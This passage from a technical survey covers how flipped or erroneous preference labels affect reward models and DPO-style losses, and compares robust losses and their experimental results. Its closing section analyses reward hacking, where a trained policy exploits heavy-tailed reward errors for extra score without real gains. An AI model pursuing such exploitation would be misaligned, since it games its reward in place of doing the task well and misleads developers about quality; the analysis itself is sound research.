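*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) extends this idea to larger groups. The method analyses how the raters' answers vary together, then takes a vote that gives more weight to more reliable raters. It was tested on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, most of whom had error rates between 15% and 40%. Robots trained on the weighted votes usually outperformed those trained on simple majority votes, especially when some raters were much more reliable than others. The method can also detect a minority that consistently disagrees with the rest, whose answers would be classed as careless under a model with a single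 lapse rate.

The final reward model in this system is plain Bradley–Terry, even though the simulated raters also made accidental errors at rates of up to 20%. The weighted vote has to remove those errors first, and any it misses have their full usual influence on the reward model.

Chhan and colleagues point out that public preference datasets seldom include both rater identities and several people's labels for the same pair, partly because of cost. Identities also help less if gross errors are spread across most raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues found for contradictions.

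## Training losses that discount or reverse suspect labels

Without rater identities or repeated labels, developers often have to handle bad labels in the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Some losses assume a single rate of flips (labels recorded backwards) for the whole dataset, and others decide for each label whether to trust, discount or reverse it. How a loss uses the flip rate matters more than the rate itself. The lapse model includes the rate in the likelihood, which almost removes the effect of a gross error. Two widely used losses apply the same rate differently and leave the estimate about as exposed to gross errors as it would be if they ignored flips.

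### Correcting a loss for a known flip rate

Let $\ell(m)$ be the penalty for a label whose preferred answer leads by a margin of $m$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a label is flipped. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues replace the penalty with

$$\tilde\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random flips, the new penalty equals the old penalty on the correct label. With enough data, minimizing it therefore finds the reward that clean labels would have given. For the logistic penalty of the Bradley–Terry model, the correction simplifies to

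$$\tilde\ell(m) = \ln(1+e^{-m}) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

The loss gives every label a small extra pull towards the answer it favours, however large the margin already is. It stays convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

The correction is right on average but can be far off in a particular dataset. Suppose the assumed flip rate is 5%, and raters in example B also judge 100 easy pairs with a feature difference of 10. If they get five wrong, the correction cancels the effect of those mistakes and the weight is 2.47. With six mistakes, the weight drops to 1.46. With four, no finite weight is best, because the 96 correct labels keep pushing the weight up. The lapse model with the same error rate gives 2.47 in all three cases.

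### How random flips can defeat a convex loss

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosting, which combines simple classifiers in a weighted vote. For any loss in a broad class of convex losses that includes the logistic loss, and any label-flip rate between 0 and one half, they construct four examples that a weighted vote classifies perfectly when the labels are clean. When labels are flipped at random at that rate, the weights that minimize the loss misclassify two of the four. More data doesn't help, because the theorem already uses the loss averaged over all possible flips.

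Their construction carries over to comparisons. Suppose only factual errors matter, and a dataset consists of many copies of four pairs. In these pairs, the better answer has

- 20 fewer errors and the same length (one pair)
- one fewer error and one paragraph less (two pairs)
- one fewer error and five more paragraphs (one pair).

A reward that counts only errors ranks all four pairs correctly. But if 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the logistic fit gives a weight of 0.146 to each error avoided and 0.177 to each extra paragraph, so it ranks the worse answer higher in the two pairs where the better one is shorter. The cause is again the leverage problem. A large weight on accuracy would produce a very large loss on the flipped labels of the 20-error pair, so the fit keeps that weight low and uses length to fit the last pair.

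*Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) argues that the cause is the restriction to weighted sums, not the convex loss. A more flexible reward could give all four pairs the same margin of 2.2, which matches a 10% flip rate and ranks every pair correctly. This is somewhat reassuring for neural reward models, but when each pair has only one label, a flexible model can also memorize the flipped labels.

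A loss can also escape the theorem by giving up convexity. In 2015, Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry studied symmetric losses, for which $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is a constant $C$. With random flips, the expected penalty is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon C,$$

so the same reward is best with and without flips, and nobody needs to know the flip rate. The logistic penalty isn't symmetric, but the sigmoid penalty $\sigma(-m)$ is. Its drawback for reward learning is that it finds which answer is better without finding by how much. In example B, 88 of 100 ordinary labels favour accuracy, and the sigmoid penalty keeps falling as the weight goes to infinity.

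### DPO and its global corrections

Let $\pi_0$ be the language model that DPO starts from and $\pi$ the one it trains. If a policy maximizes a reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, the reward of an answer must equal $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison, so the margin between the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ is

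$$m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right],$$

and DPO minimizes $-\ln\sigma(m)$. This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with the policy in place of a separate reward model.

Three variants each add one setting for the whole dataset. Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (2023) trains partly on the opposite label:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\ln\sigma(-m).$$

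Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published in 2024, applies the correction for a known flip rate:

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\ln\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, combines all $n$ labels before taking the logarithm:

$$-\beta'\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}\right).$$

The table shows the weight each loss gives in example B, treating the reward as a weighted sum and assuming a flip rate of 5% where the loss needs one. The last row is the lapse model, which puts the flip rate inside the logarithm: $-\ln[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$.

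| Loss | No reversed label | Feature difference 10 | Feature difference 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.99 | 1.27 | −0.005 |
| Conservative DPO | 1.67 | 1.08 | −0.004 |
| Robust DPO | 2.47 | 1.49 | −0.005 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 2$ | 3.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Flip rate inside the logarithm | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Conservative and robust DPO protect against random flips across the whole dataset, but neither protects against a single gross error on a high-leverage pair. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) note in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that conservative DPO's loss is an upper bound on the loss in the last row. The two losses differ only in whether the averaging happens before or after the logarithm, but only the one in the last row ignores an occasional wrong label.

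Conservative DPO can also do harm when the labels are right. It pushes every margin towards $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, or 2.9 at a 5% flip rate, which shrinks any larger margin. If raters correctly label 100 easy pairs with a feature difference of 10, the feature's weight falls from 1.67 to 0.37. Robust DPO makes the opposite error and sends the weight to infinity.

Dr. DPO ignores the odd label but overestimates the weight, because it also discounts the 12 ordinary mistakes. With $\beta' = 1$, it has the same minimum as the sigmoid penalty, and the estimated weight becomes infinite.

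### Hölder-DPO and its contamination estimate

Fujisawa and colleagues compare these losses by their influence functions. When a loss is a sum over labels, the influence of a flipped label is proportional to the gradient of its penalty. As the model's preference against the label grows, the factor in front of that gradient approaches 1 for DPO, $1-\varepsilon$ for conservative DPO, and $1+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for robust DPO. All three losses have bounded influence if the gradients of the log-probabilities are bounded, but none is redescending, meaning that a flipped label's influence does not fall to zero as that preference grows.

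Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, is based on the density-power divergence and minimizes the average of

$$-(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma} + \gamma\,\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}.$$

The pull of a label is then proportional to $\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-m)^2$, which goes to zero when the model strongly contradicts the label.

The standard density-power score includes a correction that sums over both possible labels. Hölder-DPO uses only the observed label, an approximation that Fujisawa and colleagues call coarse, and this matters when raters make ordinary mistakes. In example B, the best weight is $1.99/(2-\gamma)$ for $\gamma$ below 2. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives 1.99, with or without the odd label. At their default of $\gamma = 2$, right and wrong labels on the same pair pull the weight equally hard in opposite directions, so the more common label prevails and the weight grows without limit. A short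 training run would limit this growth, but the loss still pushes the policy to be more confident than the labels support.

The method assumes tail contamination, meaning that the true model gives flipped labels a probability close to zero. This assumption fits gross errors but not mistakes on close comparisons. It also lets Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the contamination rate without any clean labels. They multiply the model's probabilities by a scaling factor $\xi$, find the factor that fits best, and take $1-\xi$ as the contamination rate. They then flag that share of the labels, starting with the least probable.

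If the assumption fails, the estimate counts ordinary mistakes as contamination. In example B without the odd label, all 12 wrong labels are consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. Applied to the true model's predictions with $\gamma = 2$, the formula still gives about 10% contamination. The 25% that Fujisawa and colleagues found in HH may therefore include many ordinary mistakes.

Their main experiments used datasets in which flips were easy to recognize. In one, GPT2-large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, after the researchers removed pairs with nearly equal rewards. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, and Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every rate. Its contamination estimates were accurate up to 20% flips but too low after that. At 40%, it estimated 24%, and 93% of the labels it flagged were really flipped. Raising $\gamma$ to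 6 brought the estimate to 41% but lowered the share of flagged labels that were really flipped to 83%.

Hölder-DPO detected flipped labels almost perfectly in a cleaned version of HH, where GPT-4 had written the preferred answers. GPT-4's recognizable style may have made the flips easy to detect. On a multilingual dataset with 40% flips, a 12-billion-parameter model trained with Hölder-DPO beat the reference answers 64.7% of the time, compared with 60.2% for DPO. In the original HH data, removing the flagged pairs improved every method tested, and DPO trained on the remaining pairs beat Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset.

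### Whether earlier methods redescend

The lapse likelihood that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 meets Fujisawa and colleagues' definition of redescending if gradients are bounded, which they also assume for their own method. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that using this likelihood in DPO multiplies a label's usual gradient by the probability that the label was not a lapse. That probability falls to zero when the label contradicts a large margin. Fujisawa and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that no existing alignment method is redescending. Their theorem covers only DPO, IPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO.

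Fujisawa and colleagues' conclusion that a strongly contradicted label keeps a constant influence also seems wrong for Dr. DPO. Differentiating the loss over a whole dataset multiplies each label's gradient by $\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}$, divided by the average of that quantity over all labels. This factor approaches zero for a strongly contradicted label. The influence stays constant only if the loss is computed for one label at a time, because the logarithm then cancels the power.

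### RW-DPO, step by step

RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, estimates a reliability $q_i$ between 0 and 1 for every comparison. The probability of the observed label is

$$q_i\,\sigma(m_i) + (1-q_i)\,\sigma(-m_i).$$

This is the Crowd-BT formula with a separate reliability for each label instead of for each rater. A reliability of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a reliability of 0 reverses the label.

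With a free reliability for every label, the model could explain any dataset, so Luo and colleagues penalize values below 1. The penalty depends on $u = -\ln q$ and two constants, $\lambda$ and $a$:

$$\varrho(u) = \begin{cases}\lambda u - \dfrac{u^2}{2a} & \text{if } u \le a\lambda,\\[4pt] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2} & \text{if } u > a\lambda.\end{cases}$$

The penalty rises steeply at first, which keeps most reliabilities at exactly 1. It then levels off, so even a complete reversal receives a finite penalty. R3M's penalty on shifts instead keeps growing with the size of the shift.

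Training then alternates between the reliabilities and the policy:

1. Train with plain DPO first, with every reliability set to 1.
2. Divide each margin by a robust measure of how widely the margins vary. This is needed because margins grow during training, and a fixed threshold would flag more and more labels. Then compute the agreement $t_i = \tanh(z_i/2)$, where $z_i$ is the rescaled margin. It runs from −1 (the model contradicts the label) to 1 (the model agrees).
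3. If $t_i$ is zero or positive, set the reliability to 1. Otherwise, find the current slope of the penalty, $s_i = \max(\lambda + \ln(q_i)/a,\,0)$, and set

$$q_i \leftarrow \min\left\{1,\ \frac{s_i\,(1-t_i)}{2\,|t_i|\,(1+s_i)}\right\}.$$

4. Take a DPO step with these reliabilities, then return to step 2.

A lower reliability reduces the slope, which lets the reliability fall further at the next update. With the settings Luo and colleagues recommend for finding flips, the reliability of a label with a rescaled margin of −3 falls from 1 to 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37, 0.25 and finally 0. With their settings for language models, the reliability never falls below 0.54, so training discounts suspect labels but never reverses them.

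Reversing a gross error is little better than ignoring it. Reversing the odd label in example B turns it into a correct label on a very easy pair, and such labels barely affect the fit. Reversal adds more information when the margin is moderate, but a single label is then weak evidence that it was flipped.

The starting point can matter more than the choice of loss. If the odd label in example B has a feature difference of 100, the initial DPO fit already matches it, so RW-DPO leaves its reliability at 1 and treats the 88 correct labels as the contradictions. The lapse likelihood can fail in a similar way because DPO training starts with every margin at zero. At that point, the odd label's gradient is proportional to 100, while the ordinary labels' net gradient is proportional to 76 in the opposite direction. The weight therefore moves the wrong way at first, and small steps can leave it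 stuck at a minor peak just below zero, although the highest peak is at 2.47.

Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO finds the right direction for the weights in a linear model, even if a fixed share of labels is flipped. The proof assumes that the initial fit points in nearly the right direction and that the signal gets stronger as the dataset grows. It doesn't guarantee that the weights are the right size, and it doesn't cover the settings used for language models.

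### Other losses that judge each pair

Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, uses the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the model, and the rewards the model implies to predict the chance that a label was flipped. If that chance exceeds one half, training reverses the label. The prediction can use patterns across many pairs, such as more frequent mistakes on long answers, but the method recovers the right preferences only if its model of flips is accurate.

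*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) standardizes each label's margin and uses it to set three weights, for the label being clean, flipped or tied. These weights mix the ordinary DPO loss, the reversed loss, and a loss that discourages large margins. Because the standardization subtracts the average margin, a label can look flipped even if the model ranks the two responses the same way. For example, if the average margin is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a margin of 0.5 counts as evidence for a flip.

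ROPO, published in 2025, gives each pair a weight and can filter out suspicious ones.

| Method | What it estimates for each pair | Can reverse a label | Corresponds to a likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROPO | A weight, within a limit on how much data to keep | No | No |
| FA-DPO | A flip probability, predicted from features | Yes | Yes |
| PLC-DPO | Weights for clean, flipped and tied | Yes | No |
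| RW-DPO | A reliability between 0 and 1 | Yes, with suitable settings | Yes, with a penalty |

### Results with flipped labels

In Luo and colleagues' simulations, a single flip rate worked almost as well as separate reliabilities. One test came close to simulating gross errors, because it flipped only labels on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5. These flips made up 5% or 10% of the dataset. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the clean ones, while PLC-DPO flagged 99% and 15%. The average error in the direction of the weights was 0.150 radians for DPO, 0.147 for robust DPO, 0.111 for PLC-DPO, 0.092 for RW-DPO and 0.093 for Copas's 1988 likelihood, which uses one flip rate for every label.

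RW-DPO had a clearer advantage over the Copas likelihood when no labels were flipped. Its relative error in the weights was then 0.178, compared with 0.311 for the Copas likelihood, which assumed a positive flip rate, and 0.162 for DPO. All methods were tuned on clean validation labels, which a developer with a noisy dataset may not have.

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 comparisons with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They used a reward model to judge the language model's answers against those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. The table gives the win rates after two passes through the data, averaged over three runs.

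| Training loss | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO clearly produced better answers than the other losses by this measure, but probably not by finding the flipped labels. Both also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, and it also flagged 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. PLC-DPO's corrections were spread almost evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs, yet its win rates were just as high. Cho and colleagues report that PLC-DPO was better at identifying corrupted labels in their own tests. With 20% of labels corrupted, it ranked a corrupted pair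 as more suspicious than an uncorrupted one about 73% of the time.

With 30% flips, however, RW-DPO was less accurate on held-out comparisons (61.2%) than DPO (65.3%) or conservative DPO (66.9%), even though conservative DPO had the lowest win rate. RW-DPO's win rate was also robust to flips only in the second pass. After one pass, it was 48.8% without flips and 31.6% with 30% flips. The flips were spread over both easy and difficult pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare gross errors on easy pairs.

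### Which losses give a posterior

A loss corresponds to a likelihood if the probabilities it implies for the two possible labels always add up to one. DPO, the lapse model and FA-DPO meet this condition, so combining them with a prior gives an ordinary posterior. Conservative DPO does not meet it, since its probabilities add up to only 0.88 at a margin of 3 and a flip rate of 5%. Robust DPO can imply a probability above 1 for a single label, and its posterior may not exist under a flat prior.

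Hölder-DPO can support a generalized posterior if the prior is proper, but the posterior's width needs calibration. Dr. DPO does not score each label separately, and ROPO and PLC-DPO are training procedures that produce a single policy. Cho and colleagues say that PLC-DPO's weights are not calibrated probabilities. In practice, developers train a single policy with any of these losses, so even the losses that have a likelihood give only a point estimate unless someone also computes the posterior.

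RW-DPO has a likelihood, and its penalty can be read as a prior on the reliabilities. With the settings used to find flipped labels, that prior would imply that about 40% of labels are flipped, so the penalty is better understood as a tuning device than as a belief about raters.

A fully Bayesian version would average over the reliabilities instead of choosing the best value for each. Because every reliability affects only one label, and affects its probability linearly, that average is

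$$\bar q\,\sigma(m) + (1-\bar q)\,\sigma(-m),$$

where $\bar q$ is the prior mean. This is the lapse model with a lapse rate of $2(1-\bar q)$. If every label has the same independent prior, separate reliabilities therefore add nothing to the posterior over rewards.

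## What corrupted labels do to trained reward models and policies

A reward model trained on corrupted labels can still rank most pairs correctly after its margins have shrunk by half. This shrinkage is unsafe if it weakens a penalty on a rare harm, though it can look safe because smaller margins often keep a trained policy close to its starting model.

### Random swaps shrink margins before they change accuracy

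*Aligning to Illusions* begins with an experiment on whether raters notice reversed labels. Fifty online raters compared pairs of chatbot replies and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they objected to only 9% of these swaps. The paper also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by reading examples months after the release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

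The paper then tests two reward models trained on the HH dataset after a random 10% to 50% of the labels were swapped. On 8,552 unaltered pairs, the average margin halved when 16.3% of the training labels were swapped for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were swapped for Gemma 2, which has two billion. Accuracy changed little. DeBERTa's fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

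The margins shrink because random swaps make raters look less reliable. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is swapped at random and raters would otherwise prefer $a$ with probability $p$, the labels favour $a$ with probability

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With 20% of labels swapped, a margin of 2 becomes a margin of about 1. But $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$ for any swap rate below 50%, so with enough data the ranking doesn't change. A well-calibrated model's margin should therefore shrink long before its accuracy falls. At a swap rate of 32.6%, a calibrated model would keep at most 35% of its margin, but Gemma kept half, so either the corrupted model was overconfident or the original one was underconfident.

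Accuracy can stay stable even when individual rankings change. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa reversed its ranking on 11% of the test pairs, but the new mistakes and new successes mostly cancelled out. The correlation between reward and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Random swaps don't favour long answers, so the model's existing tendency to reward length probably became more visible as the rest of the signal weakened.

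Developers rarely have a model trained on clean labels, but those who do can detect the corruption by comparing its answers, pair by pair, with those of the model trained on corrupted labels. A standard statistical test detected the difference in 64% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were swapped, and in all of them when 20% were.

The paper also used the corrupted models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the chosen answers. As the swap rate rose to 50%, the gain over a random choice fell from 0.335 to zero. A gain of zero is unavoidable at 50%, because labels swapped half the time carry no information. Every corrupted model still gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

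### Tests that separate slips from gross errors

Random swaps affect both close calls and easy pairs, so these experiments mix small errors with gross ones. A test of gross errors alone has to control which pairs get swapped labels.

B-Pref, an early benchmark published by Lee and colleagues in 2021, trained simulated robots on labels from several artificial teachers. The "Mistake" teacher reversed 10% of labels regardless of the difference in reward, while the "Stoc" teacher followed the Bradley–Terry model and erred mostly on close calls. Both often led to poor performance, but B-Pref did not match their overall error rates, so we can't tell from the results which kind of error does more harm.

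Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces full confidence in the labeled answer with 95% confidence in that answer and 5% in the other. It helped only slightly. They describe this as following Christiano and colleagues, but smoothing gives the same kind of loss as conservative DPO, so the weak result is little evidence for or against lapse models.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, separated small label errors from random ones more cleanly. They used labels on a seven-step scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and trained a reward model that learns the boundaries between steps. They corrupted the labels in two ways. One moved a label up or down by a single step, which can weaken a preference but never reverse it. The other replaced the label with a random step, which is how a lapse model describes a careless rater.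 The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one step | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one step did no measurable harm. Random replacement did, but it took replacing a quarter of the labels to lower the score by four points, and that much noise did not lower the score on a second benchmark. A random label favors the wrong response three times in seven, so replacing 25% of labels reverses about 11% of clear preferences. These errors are large and frequent, but the test spreads them over all pairs rather than targeting those with high leverage.

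*Aligning to Illusions* swapped 30% of the labels, either on the easy pairs, which had the largest margins, or on the hard pairs, which had the smallest. Surprisingly, swapping the hard pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, and DeBERTa reversed its ranking on 40% of test pairs. Swapping the easy pairs left the signal largely intact, and DeBERTa reversed its ranking on 23%.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts the opposite. Suppose a reward has one weight and the feature differences follow a Gaussian distribution. The easiest 30% of pairs, those with the largest margins, then supply at least 58% of the evidence about the weight's sign, and the hardest 30% supply at most 7%. Reversing every easy label should therefore flip its sign, while reversing every hard one should barely matter. The paper's argument that close calls drive most of the learning holds for correct labels, but reversed labels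 shift the weight most when the pair is easy.

Other evidence supports the prediction. Robots trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss performed very badly when Bukharin and colleagues reversed the labels on the 25% of pairs with the largest differences in true reward. *Aligning to Illusions* doesn't specify how it measured the margins, and an unusual definition might explain its result. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result is weak evidence that errors on easy pairs are harmless.

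### How the reward's scale moves the policy

Training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, which is normally the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt, training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

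where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting gives $J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses the same formula to describe an idealized form of this kind of training.

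Dividing the probabilities of two answers removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Training therefore multiplies the reference odds by the exponential of the margin. The table applies this to example B with $\beta = 1$. The reference policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, and one has one fewer factual error than the other.

| Inferred from | Weight | Odds for the more accurate answer | KL divergence from the reference |
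|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no reversed label | 1.99 | 7.3 | 0.33 |
| Bradley–Terry, reversed label with feature difference 10 | 1.27 | 3.5 | 0.17 |
| Bradley–Terry, reversed label with feature difference 100 | −0.005 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Lapse rate of 10%, with or without the reversed label | 2.47 | 11.9 | 0.42 |

Implosion shrinks the reward weight toward zero, which keeps the policy near the reference, while an inflated weight moves it further away. The contaminated Bradley–Terry fit therefore does better than the lapse model on the third test of failing safely, whether the policy becomes bolder, even though its estimate of the weight is much less accurate.

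This protection depends on $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, which makes them about 450 million to one without the reversed label and 310,000 to one with it at a feature difference of 10. Either policy would almost always choose the more accurate answer.

The protection also disappears if the developer adjusts $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes as common. Halving every reward then has no effect, because training halves $\beta$ to compensate. If only the weight on accuracy falls sharply, the policy still changes as much as before, but the remaining features, such as confident prose, now determine how it changes.

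The same issue complicates a result from Afsharrad and colleagues. On the pairs that each model ranked wrongly, the average margin was 0.50 for their model and 3.83 for a plain Bradley–Terry model, and the largest margins were about 2.5 and 20. But their method also penalizes large thresholds between the steps, which tends to shrink the whole reward, so part of the improvement may be a change of units. A smaller scale makes the policy more cautious if $\beta$ is fixed, but makes no difference if $\beta$ is chosen to reach a target divergence.

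### When a vanishing penalty is unsafe

Staying close to the reference model is safe only if that model behaves acceptably. If it sometimes gives dangerous answers, training is supposed to move the policy away from them, so the reward has to penalize them. Datasets may include few comparisons that involve a rare harm, so one gross error can outweigh the correct labels.

Suppose raters score the severity of a harm from 0 to 10, and each step lowers the reward by an unknown penalty $w$. The prior for $w$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. In each of the six comparisons that involve the harm, the answers differ by one step and the rater prefers the safer one. Then someone records one more comparison backwards. The table shows where the posterior for $w$ peaks.

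| Reversed label | Bradley–Terry | Lapse rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.26 | 2.22 |
| Severity difference of 1 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Severity difference of 5 | 0.06 | 2.22 |
| Severity difference of 10 | −0.08 | 2.22 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the penalty disappears when the reversed pair differs by five steps and changes sign when it differs by ten. At ten steps, the posterior gives a probability of about 70% that the harm makes an answer better. The posterior also narrows as the error grows, with its standard deviation falling from about 1.2 to 0.3.

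Training amplifies the effect of even a small negative penalty, such as −0.08. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer of severity 10 once in 1,000 prompts, and otherwise gives a harmless answer of equal quality. With the original penalty of 2.26 and $\beta = 1$, training makes the dangerous answer several billion times rarer. With a penalty of −0.08 and the same $\beta$, training makes it about twice as common. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the penalty is still −0.08, the trained policy gives the dangerous answer about 70% of the time.

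The lapse model keeps the penalty, but its posterior also reflects the conflict in the ratings. With the ten-step reversal, the posterior has a second, narrower peak just below zero, about three-quarters as high as the main one. The probability that the harm improves an answer rises from about 1% to 11%. A system using Thompson sampling would therefore still act as if the harm improved answers about one time in nine, so a developer should use a more cautious rule for serious harms.

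### Assuming that raters are too careful

A developer can also make a policy too bold by overestimating how reliably raters choose the better item. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using a rationality coefficient $b$ that multiplies every margin. The rater chooses at random when $b = 0$ and approaches perfect consistency as $b$ grows.

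They simulated people giving demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops in small grid worlds, and inferred the reward with exact Bayesian inference over 1,000 candidates. When the simulated people were much noisier than the default of $b = 1$ assumed, the inferred rewards led to much worse behaviour. Assuming too low a value did far less harm. Three short proofs explain the asymmetry:

1. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards whatever value of $b$ the model assumes.
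2. As the assumed $b$ rises, the posterior concentrates on fewer rewards.
3. If the person makes one suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $b$ rises.

Suppose, for example, that only two rewards are possible: each factual error avoided is worth either 1 or −1, with equal prior probability. Raters judge ten pairs that each differ by one error and get eight right. Then one label, on a pair that differs by ten errors, is recorded backwards. The log odds in favour of the correct reward are $b(8 - 2 - 10)$, or $-4b$. The correct reward therefore has a probability of 27% with $b = 0.25$, 1.8% with $b = 1$, and about six in a million with $b = 3$. The wrong reward is more probable at any positive $b$, but by less when $b$ is lower.

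The danger arises only if something fixes the scale of the reward, as the list of candidates does here and in the grid worlds. In example B, which has a flat prior, doubling $b$ halves the inferred weight, so the odds in the policy table fall from 7.3 to 2.7 and the policy becomes more cautious. A developer therefore needs to know whether the prior restricts the reward's scale before deciding whether a high or low coefficient is safer.

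Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating $b$ by asking people to give feedback on tasks with a known reward. In a study with seven participants, this improved inference from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the control interface was slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, where people were already nearly perfect. In simulations it also helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with excessive optimism.

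A gross error in the calibration data would lower the estimate of $b$, for the same reason it lowers the weight in example B. When the reward's scale is fixed, a low estimate is safer than a high one, but the model would learn less from sound labels.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

Even a policy that stays very close to its reference policy can exploit some errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove this for heavy-tailed rewards, which occasionally give an enormous score to an output of the reference policy. For any chosen reward level and any chosen limit on divergence from the reference, some policy has an average reward above that level and a divergence below that limit.

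The policy achieves this by making a few extreme outputs slightly more common. Let $q$ be the reference probability of a score above $t$, and raise that probability to $\alpha$ while leaving everything else in proportion. If both are small and $\alpha$ is much larger than $q$, the divergence is about

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{q} - \alpha.$$

Setting $\alpha = 10/t$ adds at least about 10 to the average score. The table compares the downside for a heavy tail and a light one.

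| Threshold $t$ | Heavy tail, $q = t^{-3}$ | Light tail, $q = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

As the policy picks more extreme outputs, the divergence from the reference policy needed for the same gain falls towards zero with the heavy tail but stays near 10 with the light one. If errors in the reward cause the heavy tail and true quality has a light tail, the extra score comes from the errors, and the policy may be no better than the reference.

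Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty keeps raising true quality if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. Their negative result shows only that bad low-divergence policies exist, and ordinary training may not find them.

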